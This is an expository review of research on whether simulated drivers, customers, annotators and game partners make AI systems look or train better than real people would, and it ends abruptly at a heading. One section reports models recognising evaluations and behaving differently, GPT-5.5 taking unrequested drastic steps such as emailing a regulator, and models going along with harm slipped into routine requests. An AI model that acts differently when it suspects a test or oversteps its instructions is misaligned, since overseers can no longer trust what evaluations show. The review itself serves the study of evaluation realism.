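Liu and colleagues used this method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program. They ran it for about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity, with the usual traffic made more dangerous as just described. They estimated a crash rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

The human figure covers only recorded crashes, on a wider range of roads. Those differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 1,000, though they could matter a great deal if the two rates were close. At the program's crash rate, 10,000 miles of normal traffic would produce about 30 crashes, so importance sampling was hardly necessary.

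The test also showed why Autoware collided with other cars. When it had the right of way, it didn't slow down for an aggressive driver approaching from a side road, and responded only once the other car was in its path. This caused several collisions in roundabouts. The fault would never have appeared in a simulation where every driver yields when the rules require it.

Another fault occurred without serious misbehavior. When a car entering a small roundabout encroached slightly on Autoware's path, Autoware sometimes planned a new route around the car and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the team reported it.

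Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware a separate test with 14 set situations, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It passed six. (The paper's introduction says eight, but the results for the individual situations list six.) A single collision in any version of a situation counts as a failure, so Autoware failed the cut-in situation even though it avoided a crash in 32 of 46 versions.

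The team designed the cut-ins using 11,701 real ones from a public dataset and sorted possible versions by how hard the self-driving car would have to brake. They left out the trivial ones and those that no driver could survive, and tested more of the difficult ones. The program's 14 failures in 46 tests therefore show which situations it can't handle, but not how often it would fail on real roads. The laps of Mcity provide an estimate of how often it crashes.

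### Traffic with a dial for aggression

Many developers only want difficult traffic and don't need to know how common it is. *Apollo World* (2026) presents a simulator built by Baidu, which runs a robotaxi service in China and elsewhere. Each type of road user has a list of 2,048 possible short movements, and by default the model always picks the most probable one. A driver who would run the light 2% of the time therefore never runs it, much like the averaging driver produced by simple behavior cloning.

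A developer can instead have the model sample from the more probable movements and favor aggressive or conservative ones. The setting takes account of speed, acceleration and turning, as well as how close the other road user comes to the self-driving car. On a set of crowded scenes, this changed how often simulated road users collided with the self-driving car:

| Setting | Collision rate |
|---|---|
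| Conservative | 2.1% |
| Default | 3.8% |
| Aggressive | 15.6% |

The dial works, but none of its settings corresponds to a known share of real drivers. Baidu's team chose the scenes for their dense interactions, so even the default rate can't be applied to an ordinary trip. As with HDSim, developers can use the dial to find out how a car fails under pressure, but not how often it would crash. They can also check whether a new version performs better under the same pressure.

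Other parts of the simulator reduce bad driving. In its last stage of training, the model receives a large penalty for collisions. This cut its overall collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, while its average distance from the recorded paths rose from 0.74 to 0.78 meters. When the trained model is running, a separate planner can also take over from any simulated driver who is about to crash. It works like NeuralNDE's safety mapping network but has no acceptance probability, so a crash happens only if the planner can't find a safe alternative. Developers can switch the planner off, and probably should when testing how a car copes with careless drivers.

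### Crashes modeled on real ones

Programs that generate dangerous traffic often steer another car into the one being tested. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two such programs with reconstructions of real crashes. Drivers in the real crashes typically braked as the collision approached, while those in the generated crashes mostly kept accelerating. A self-driving car may have no way to avoid a driver who does that, so such a crash reveals little about how well it drives.

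Their own program, CrashSim, starts from a recorded scene of ordinary driving. A model that interprets images and text identifies a car that could plausibly cause a conflict, and what kind of conflict. CrashSim then searches a small library of real crashes for a similar one, adapts its timing and relative movement to the recorded scene, and uses them to guide a traffic generator trained on normal driving.

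The emergency response took up 32% of the sequence of events in real crashes and 22% in CrashSim's. That share fell to 12% when the team removed CrashSim's library of real examples, so the examples made the simulated drivers more realistic, though the drivers still respond too little. The mix of crash types was close to US statistics, except that CrashSim produced too many lane-change crashes because the original scenes contained many cars in adjacent lanes.

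Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to create more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving programs on them. The programs' scores differed by 0.08 in ordinary scenes and by 0.58 in the generated ones. Any harder test might spread the scores out, so the wider gap alone doesn't show that the new ranking is right. But the failures were informative. A program that had learned by imitation tended to brake late or not at all when the car ahead slowed down, while a rule-based one swerved so abruptly that the car became unstable.

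A realistic mix of crash types doesn't show how many miles of safe driving separate crashes, even though it can make these scenes look like a sample of real traffic. Estimating a program's crash rate also requires counting how often such conflicts arise in ordinary driving.

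## Do cooperative simulated users make AI agents look better than they are?

Developers of customer-service agents need customers to test them on, and using a language model is much cheaper than hiring a person. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test in which a language model plays the customer, following a written instruction. In one retail task, the customer has to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer has to exchange only the thermostat. The agent, a second language model, doesn't see the instruction. It has to find out what the customer wants, follow the shop's written policy, and use software tools to look up and change orders.

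At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. The agent must also have given the customer any information the task calls for (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, *Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The test's successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). Newer tests such as *T1-Bench* (2026) still rely on a simulated customer.

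### The same test with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with 451 people recruited online in the US. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulators.

With people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. Chance could move the human figure by about 4 points either way, which is too little to explain a 14-point gap, although the highest of 31 results is probably slightly inflated by chance. The gap matters more to a company that needs reliability. If all tasks were equally hard, an agent with a 77.8% success rate would complete four in a row 37% of the time, compared with 16% for an agent with a 63.6% success rate.

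The simulated customers wrote very differently from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a polite word such as "please" | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Propose a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if the customer has it, the order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three messages.

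Very little of this is misbehavior. On a subset of 50 tasks, only 1.3% of people's messages contained emotional language, the same rate as when GPT-5-mini played the customer. Zhou and colleagues report that people accused the agent more often, but most of the "easy mode" they describe probably comes from simulated customers volunteering complete information rather than from a lack of angry ones.

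### Whose failure is it?

The lower success rate with people may be partly due to the people playing the customers. If one of them forgets the second half of the instruction, the database ends up in the wrong state and the agent is marked as failing. Real customers can't make this mistake because they aren't following an instruction sheet. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, the person playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded. In 33% of those that passed, the person thought it had failed or only partly succeeded.

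Seshadri and colleagues, whose study also used τ-bench, read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to determine who caused the failures. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5%. With simulated customers, they blamed the customer for 40.0% and the agent for 48.9%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's execution errors and too little on misunderstandings with customers.

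The human success rate may also be too high, because Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant hadn't played the customer with reasonable effort. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 9 of the 11 bad ones and 6 of the 40 good ones. This filtering is sensible for an experiment, but a real shop also has to serve careless customers.

### Scoring a simulator

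Zhou and colleagues combined their comparisons into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right)$$

The four $D$ scores cover communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several measures. If $M$ is the simulator's figure on a measure and $H$ is the human figure, the measure scores

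$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores $100 \times 2(15.3)/(49.0+15.3) \approx 48$.

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap at each level, and averaged the gaps. Eval measures how closely a language model's ratings of the agent match people's. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale.

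One batch of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with the others. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and only 45.1 on communication style. Stronger models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

The index detects missing misbehavior better than the one-sided divergence does, if the behavior has its own measure. If people make accusations in 1% of messages and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0 on that measure. But accusation is one of three measures in one of six components, so that 0 lowers the index by at most 5.6 points. The index also compares averages, so it can't distinguish a population in which everyone is occasionally curt from one in which a few people are always curt.

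### Attempts to make the customers more realistic

Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had fine-tuned to sound human or to play users, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. Their index scores ranged from only 46.9 to 67.2, so the lower success rates don't appear to reflect realism. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to poor instruction following. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

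*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, interprets a similar result differently. Naous and colleagues trained user models on real conversations and found that assistants performed substantially worse with them, which the survey takes as evidence that cooperative simulators had been hiding weaknesses. Both interpretations could be right, because Naous and colleagues used coding and math problems, while a τ-bench customer has to keep track of order details and several conditions. A low success rate alone can't show whether a simulated customer is realistic or just incompetent.

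Fine-tuning seems to work better when the training conversations come from the same kind of service. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecom company. Sixteen volunteers from the company compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best fine-tuned model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones. Its Elo score (a rating based on pairwise comparisons) was 1103, compared with 1111 for real conversations and 845 for GPT-4o-mini.

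A trained classifier still separated the best model's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each conversation can seem plausible to a reader even if the collection isn't representative. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the customers' coherence, it gave real customers 4.52 and its own simulated customers 4.98, so a builder who selected for coherence would choose the less realistic customers.

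Zhou and colleagues also tried prompting, which takes fewer resources than training. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On the 50-task subset, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Emotional language had matched the human rate of 1.3% but fell to 0.7%, despite the request for frustration. The calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

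The researchers call this a small initial experiment and don't rule out that prompting could work. Mehri and colleagues partly closed the gap with another approach, combining pairs of simulators that reproduce different parts of human behavior.

### People who can really walk away

The 451 people were playing roles too. Someone paid to book an imaginary flight never decides that it costs too much, and has little reason to get angry when the booking fails. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

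At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. A language model then rated both the real message and the simulated one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored higher than the real ones by an average of 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid and 0.40 points for those who never did. The customers who never paid resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but in 13.5% of the simulated ones.

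Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. Its overall bias fell to a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers barely changed, because the simulator also became too reluctant when playing people who went on to buy.

The model that labels messages for the scale may mislabel short ones as refusals. Chen found the same pattern with a labeling model from another family, which makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. The method may also miss part of the problem because it compares only messages, so it can't compare a simulated reply with the silence of a customer who has already left.

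Training simulators to be helpful seems to remove acceptable behavior, such as declining to buy, along with rudeness. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers deliberated about buying, compared with 45% of real ones. A company that tested a pushy agent on these simulated customers could therefore think it much more effective than it is.

### Which customers the simulator resembles

Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both user and agent, and sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded. They chose three tasks at each of the six success levels, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5, and gave each participant four of these 18 tasks.

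The simulation underestimated the agent on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation and 39.0% with people. The gap averaged 15.1 points across all difficulty levels. Because the errors partly canceled out, the overall success rates were much closer, at 50% in simulation and 45.2% with US participants.

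Some of the error on the hardest tasks is probably due to how the team chose them. An agent may fail a task five times in a row through bad luck. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after five failures is 1 in 7, or 14%, so another set of simulated runs would probably have scored above zero too. The same calculation puts the moderately hard tasks at 57%, which is still far above the 39.0% with people. So the evidence that simulation overstates success on moderately hard tasks is stronger than the evidence that it understates success on the hardest ones, though each result rests on only three tasks.

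The match also depended on who the customers were. Within the US, the team compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| US participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulation's overall rate of 50% is almost exactly right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

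Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation fit Indian participants as poorly as speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a gap of 18.9 points for both. The gap was 17.6 points for Nigerians, 15.6 for Kenyans, and 13.0 for US speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rates didn't differ significantly between countries.

Dialect isn't misbehavior either, so a builder who adds rude customers but has them all write standard English would still overstate how well the agent serves some groups. Making the customers less polite seems to affect the groups differently. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite words at most once or twice per conversation, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. These changes are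 hard to interpret because 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level in the new runs.

### Difficult customers by design

Human studies show the total effect of realistic customers but not which behaviors matter. Shim and colleagues tested their four kinds of difficult customer one at a time, starting from an ordinary cooperative simulator:

- For unavailable requests, a language model adds three wishes to the customer's goal that the agent's tools can't fulfill.
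- For digressions, the customer mixes in small talk based on a randomly chosen persona.
- For impatience, the customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation after a first outburst.
- For incomplete messages, the simulator shortens the customer's text drastically or cuts it off partway through.

A separate program tracks what the customer has said so that the agent eventually gets all the information it needs. The agent's extra failures therefore come from handling the customer badly, not from missing information.

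The researchers tested five agents on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of booking tasks for restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. Averaged over the agents, the relative drop in success compared with cooperative customers was:

| Behavior | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable requests | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| Digressions | 30.7% | 27.6% |
| Impatience | 7.8% | 13.4% |
| Incomplete messages | 24.2% | 11.1% |

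Friendly chatter hurt the agents' performance far more than anger did. Agents distracted by small talk more often failed to make a booking or take a necessary action, while angry customers mostly made them apologize more. Both behaviors took up time, and a task counts as failed if the agent hasn't finished within 30 steps. GPT-4.1-nano, which drew the most complaints for ignoring small talk, often ran out of steps. With a higher limit, agents might eventually have completed some of the failed tasks, although a real customer might have given up sooner.

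The strongest agent in the study, GPT-4.1-mini, was much less affected. On τ-bench, it succeeded 45.5% of the time with cooperative customers, 45.1% with impatient ones, 39.5% with digressing ones and 33.8% with customers who were both impatient and digressing. All five agents are far behind the best current models, so the size of these effects may be out of date.

Every customer in these tests is difficult, which is unlikely in a real population. If one customer in ten digressed this way, GPT-4.1-mini's overall success on τ-bench would fall by 0.6 points, or by 1.2 if those customers were also impatient. So occasional customers like these probably don't explain a gap as large as the 14 points between the 451 people and the easiest simulator.

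How the misbehavior is simulated also affects an agent's measured success. Shim and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ tasks with simulated customers who digressed and sent incomplete messages. The agent succeeded on 87.6% of tasks when a prompt described these behaviors to the simulated customer, and on 76.1% with the full simulator. Nine human judges preferred the full simulator's customers about 70% of the time, which suggests that they are more natural than the prompted ones, but not that they match real customers.

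### Can the agent tell that the customer isn't real?

A simulated customer can also mislead a tester if the agent detects that the customer is simulated and behaves differently as a result. Adding the right number of rude customers wouldn't fix that, because the agent would still treat even polite simulated customers differently from polite real ones.

Simulated users' messages contain clues that a human didn't write them. Veyret and colleagues found that a classifier shown a real support chat up to a given message could tell with 92.9% accuracy whether the customer or GPT-4o-mini had written that message. This doesn't show that an agent would notice the difference without special training. But in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), text written in the style of AI researchers made models 13% to 27% more likely to indicate that they were being evaluated,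 even when their instructions said otherwise.

Models are very good at spotting tests when researchers ask them directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of conventional tests, and only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named in a particular way, so this is weak evidence that models recognize simulated people.

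Safety audits are a closer comparison because one language model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's tool calls. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed each tested model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

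The team then had the auditing model draft several versions of each message, revise them using the tested model's criticism, and send the most realistic one. With this change, the audits won 26% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% to 23% for the others. The tested models also voiced suspicion less often, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before.

The models' behavior changed too, with scores for worrying behavior rising for the two Claude models and Gemini and falling for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to what the users asked for. In the original audits, users often announced a harmful plan, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the realistic audits, users slipped the harm into routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along more often. GPT-5.5's worrying behavior had mostly been drastic steps nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, which the realistic audits no longer provoked. Because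 the requests changed along with the realism, the experiment can't show how much of the change in behavior came from models no longer recognizing the test.

In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

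None of this directly shows that agents treat simulated customers better than real ones. To find out, a tester could keep the task and tools fixed and change only who writes the customer's messages. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar approach for coding, which uses logs of the institute's own work to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment.

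A tester with access to real conversations can test a single reply without simulating the user. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified these conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. The method also keeps typos, insults and vague requests as frequent as they were in the sampled conversations. But those users were reacting to an older model, and the method can't show how they would have answered the new one.

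## What happens to an assistant trained on simulated people who are too well behaved?

Training an assistant on unrealistic customers changes it to suit them, whereas testing it on them only produces a wrong score.

The effect depends on whether the simulated people are conversation partners or annotators. If conversation partners never misbehave, the assistant gets no experience with misbehavior from them. Annotators who never make mistakes may teach the assistant better than careless ones would, but they can mislead researchers about how training works with real annotators.

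### Annotators who never slip

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built an imitation of RLHF so that researchers could compare training methods without paying people. They first had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers, always with the same prompt. It agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (66%). But GPT-4 was much more consistent. A single human judgment differed from the majority of three other human judgments 35% of the time, and for GPT-4 the equivalent figure was 10%.

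The researchers then made the annotators less consistent. They set up 13 annotators using three OpenAI models and various prompts, including one that favored long answers and one that favored short ones. They also reversed 25% of the judgments at random. This raised the disagreement rate to 43%, somewhat above the human rate.

They trained separate reward models on judgments from people, from the noisy annotators and from GPT-4 alone, then used each to improve a small language model. They measured its win rate, which is how often annotators preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. With people and with the noisy annotators, the win rate rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising, a pattern called reward over-optimization. When GPT-4 alone supplied both the training judgments and the final verdicts, the win rate never fell.

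A researcher who had only the clean simulation would have concluded that developers can safely optimize for much longer than they really can. The researcher would also have wrongly preferred best-of-1024 to reinforcement learning, because it did much better in the clean simulation. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With human feedback, reinforcement learning had a win rate of 55.1%, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024.

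### How careless judgments cause over-optimization

Random reversals don't change which answer annotators prefer on average. If they choose answer A with probability $p$, then after 25% of judgments are reversed, the probability is

$$0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

This is above one half whenever $p$ is, so a reward model with unlimited data would still learn the right order. But the reversals halve the margin, and detecting a margin half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. Dubois and colleagues had comparisons for only 10,000 instructions, so their reward model made more mistakes.

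Stronger optimization then makes those mistakes more likely to be selected. Suppose one in every 500 answers is bad but gets the reward model's top score. Best-of-16 will pick such an answer about 3% of the time, but best-of-1024 will pick one 87% of the time. In the experiments, best-of-$n$ worked best at around 16 answers.

The researchers used best-of-$n$ to test the reversals and the 13 annotators separately and find out which kind of inconsistency mattered. Without reversals, the win rate kept rising with both the single GPT-4 annotator and the group of 13. Reversals alone seemed to cause over-optimization, and combining them with the 13 annotators caused the most. So random, honest errors had more effect than differences in taste, which aren't misbehavior at all.

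This shows that careless judgments can cause over-optimization, but not that they caused it with the human annotators. The team chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced the effect; 17.5% did not. The human annotators' disagreement rate was 35%. The rate was 26% for the 13 simulated annotators without reversals, who didn't produce the effect, and 43% for those with reversals, who did.

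The human annotators were also more careful than a typical group. Dubois and colleagues selected 16 of 34 applicants with a qualification test, then dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 about half the time, the rate expected from random clicking.

### When the clean annotator is the better teacher

The same noise that makes the simulation useful for research makes it worse for training an assistant. Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge models that had learned from different annotators:

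| Source of training judgments | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Training with the noisy annotators achieved nothing that people could detect. A developer who wants to know when to stop training on human feedback needs annotators who make mistakes, while one who wants to replace human feedback should use the most accurate annotator available. (Human judgments were inconsistent too, yet worked best, perhaps because they reflected the tastes of the people who judged the result.)

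Every version of the simulation reproduced some of the human annotators' habits. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the 13 simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. After reinforcement learning on human judgments, the average answer grew from 278 to 683 characters.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) tried to make simulated users better judges by training them to rate each answer from 1 to 5 before replying to it. In a separate set of conversations that real users had rated, the smallest trained simulator's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.38, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary prompted model of the same size. But using these more humanlike ratings as rewards barely improved the resulting assistant, which met 41.4% of the requirements in a benchmark of real requests, compared with 40.5%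 for an assistant trained on the prompted model's ratings. The study didn't vary the amount of noise, so the best evidence on careless annotators is still an experiment with one small model from 2023.

### Partners in a kitchen

The first clear evidence about simulated partners came from a cooking game. Game-playing programs often learn by self-play, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explained why this works better for competition than for cooperation. In their competitive example, a program that plans for a perfect opponent gets 3 points if the opponent plays perfectly and 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, a program that plans for a perfect partner gets 8 points if the partner plays perfectly but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

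The experiment used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot and deliver the soup. Some programs learned by playing with copies of themselves or with one another. Another learned by playing with a partner trained to imitate recordings of people. The first group did very well among themselves but much worse with a separate model of human play. The program trained with the imitation partner did far better with that model. It also did better with real people in most of the five kitchens, but by a smaller margin.

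The cloned partner made human mistakes, but it also had ordinary human habits. Programs that learn only with one another can settle on conventions that no person would understand, so some of the benefit probably came from learning how people normally play.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding unskilled partners to training isn't enough. An earlier method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains a program with both finished and half-trained partners so that it meets different levels of skill. In one simulated kitchen, onion soup was the most efficient dish, and all of those partners learned to make it. When a human player started a tomato soup instead, the program added onions and ruined it.

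Yu and colleagues gave each simulated partner a random hidden preference, such as a liking for tomatoes. A program trained with these partners, and without any human data, scored higher with real people than programs trained by earlier methods. Choosing tomatoes is a mistake only if players are supposed to score as many points as possible. The program needed practice with partners who wanted something else, whether or not they were good at the game.

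### The same assistant with different simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a similar experiment with conversational assistants. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. The same two language models scored every conversation, which lasted up to five exchanges. All the simulated users came from one 14-billion-parameter model:

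- The basic role-player was the model with a prompt describing a user and a goal.
- The second version was the same, except that each conversation began with a real user's message.
- The third version added a randomly chosen personality. Some of these users were impatient, some made frequent typos, and some asked for things the assistant couldn't do.
- The fine-tuned user had learned to imitate the human side of about 269,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It also started from a real message.

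In one study, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two assistants answered side by side, and the participant chose the better answer at each of at least five turns. The assistant trained with the basic role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so roughly 100,000 simulated conversations had produced no improvement that people could detect. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user did modestly better, winning 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-player.

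The team tested the other versions automatically. WildBench consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements. They also had each assistant talk to a new simulated user, fine-tuned on conversations from a later period, and had language models score the results from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Score with the new simulated user |
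|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Role-player with a real first message | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Role-player with added personalities | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 82.8 |

A developer who tested each assistant only with the simulated user it had trained with would have missed the problem. When tested with the basic role-player, the assistant trained with that role-player improved from 68.5 to 88.5, nearly matching the 88.7 scored by the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. When tested with the fine-tuned user, the first assistant scored 72.9 and the second scored 82.5.

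A larger role-playing model didn't solve the problem. Assistants trained with newer role-playing models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, with personalities added, met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, not significantly different from 57.7%. Larger fine-tuned models did produce better assistants. Versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more accurately.

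### Was it the misbehavior?

These results show that an assistant learns more from realistic users than from role-players, but the two differ in many ways. Realistic users word things differently, leave out information, change direction and stop when they have had enough. Several details of the results suggest that misbehavior contributed little to the improvement.

Suh and colleagues trained the fine-tuned user on a version of the data that excluded conversations flagged as toxic by automatic filters. The same kind of filtering had removed 1.54 million of about 4.74 million conversations in the larger dataset behind the new simulated user. The role-player was the less successful simulator, even though its prompt explicitly instructed it to misspell words, give wrong information and make vague requests.

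Real first messages also account for 3.0 of the 7.9 WildBench points that separate the basic role-player from the fine-tuned user. The human study compared those same two versions, so its result combines the effects of realistic openings and realistic replies.

The team also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write the next reply in recorded conversations. It met 61.0% of the requirements on WildBench, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, though WildBench favors this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. With the new simulated user, this assistant scored 80.9, below the 82.8 of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user but well above all the role-player versions. Most of the advantage over the role-player versions seems to come from training on what real people write.

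The added personalities test bad behavior more directly. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of head-to-head comparisons on WildBench against the one trained without them, which could easily be chance. But it gained 2.1 points with the new simulated user, a clear difference given the small margin of error. The results could both be right, because WildBench can't measure how well an assistant handles a difficult person over several messages. The personalities also mixed impatience with typos and impossible requests, so we can't tell whether impatience alone caused the gain.

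(The design of this version avoided a trap. The training method compares five conversations that start the same way and reinforces the better ones. If only one of the five users had been impatient, the assistant could have lost points for bad luck, so Suh and colleagues gave all five the same personality.)

Naous and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning the simulated user. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with 4-billion-parameter simulated users, all starting from real messages. When an outside model supplied the reward, the assistant met 39.8% of WildBench requirements after training with a prompted user and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. Suh and colleagues found a 5.1-point gap in a similar comparison with the same assistant. The smaller simulators may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different judges and training data, which again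 excluded toxic conversations.

A fairer test of misbehavior's effect would be to fine-tune one simulated user on real conversations and another on the same conversations with the hostile or dishonest messages removed, then train an assistant with each.

The nearest existing experiment comes from Shim and colleagues, whose difficult customers appeared earlier as a test. They also used them for training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter agent on successful conversations between a stronger agent and simulated customers, then tested it on 89 booking tasks, four times each:

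| Customers in the test | Trained on cooperative customers only | Difficult customers added |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Making impossible requests | 61.2% | 85.7% |
| Digressing | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| Impatient | 85.1% | 89.6% |
| Sending incomplete messages | 73.0% | 78.4% |

Practice with difficult customers didn't make the agent worse with cooperative ones. The average success rate rose from 78.8% to 86.9%, but about 60% of that increase came from impossible requests, which usually reflect a misunderstanding of what the service offers. The 4.5-point gain with impatient customers could be due to chance, since there were only 356 conversations on each side. The test customers also came from the same simulator as the training customers, and Suh and colleagues' results show how much of an improvement can disappear when the simulator changes.

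### Users who are easy to please

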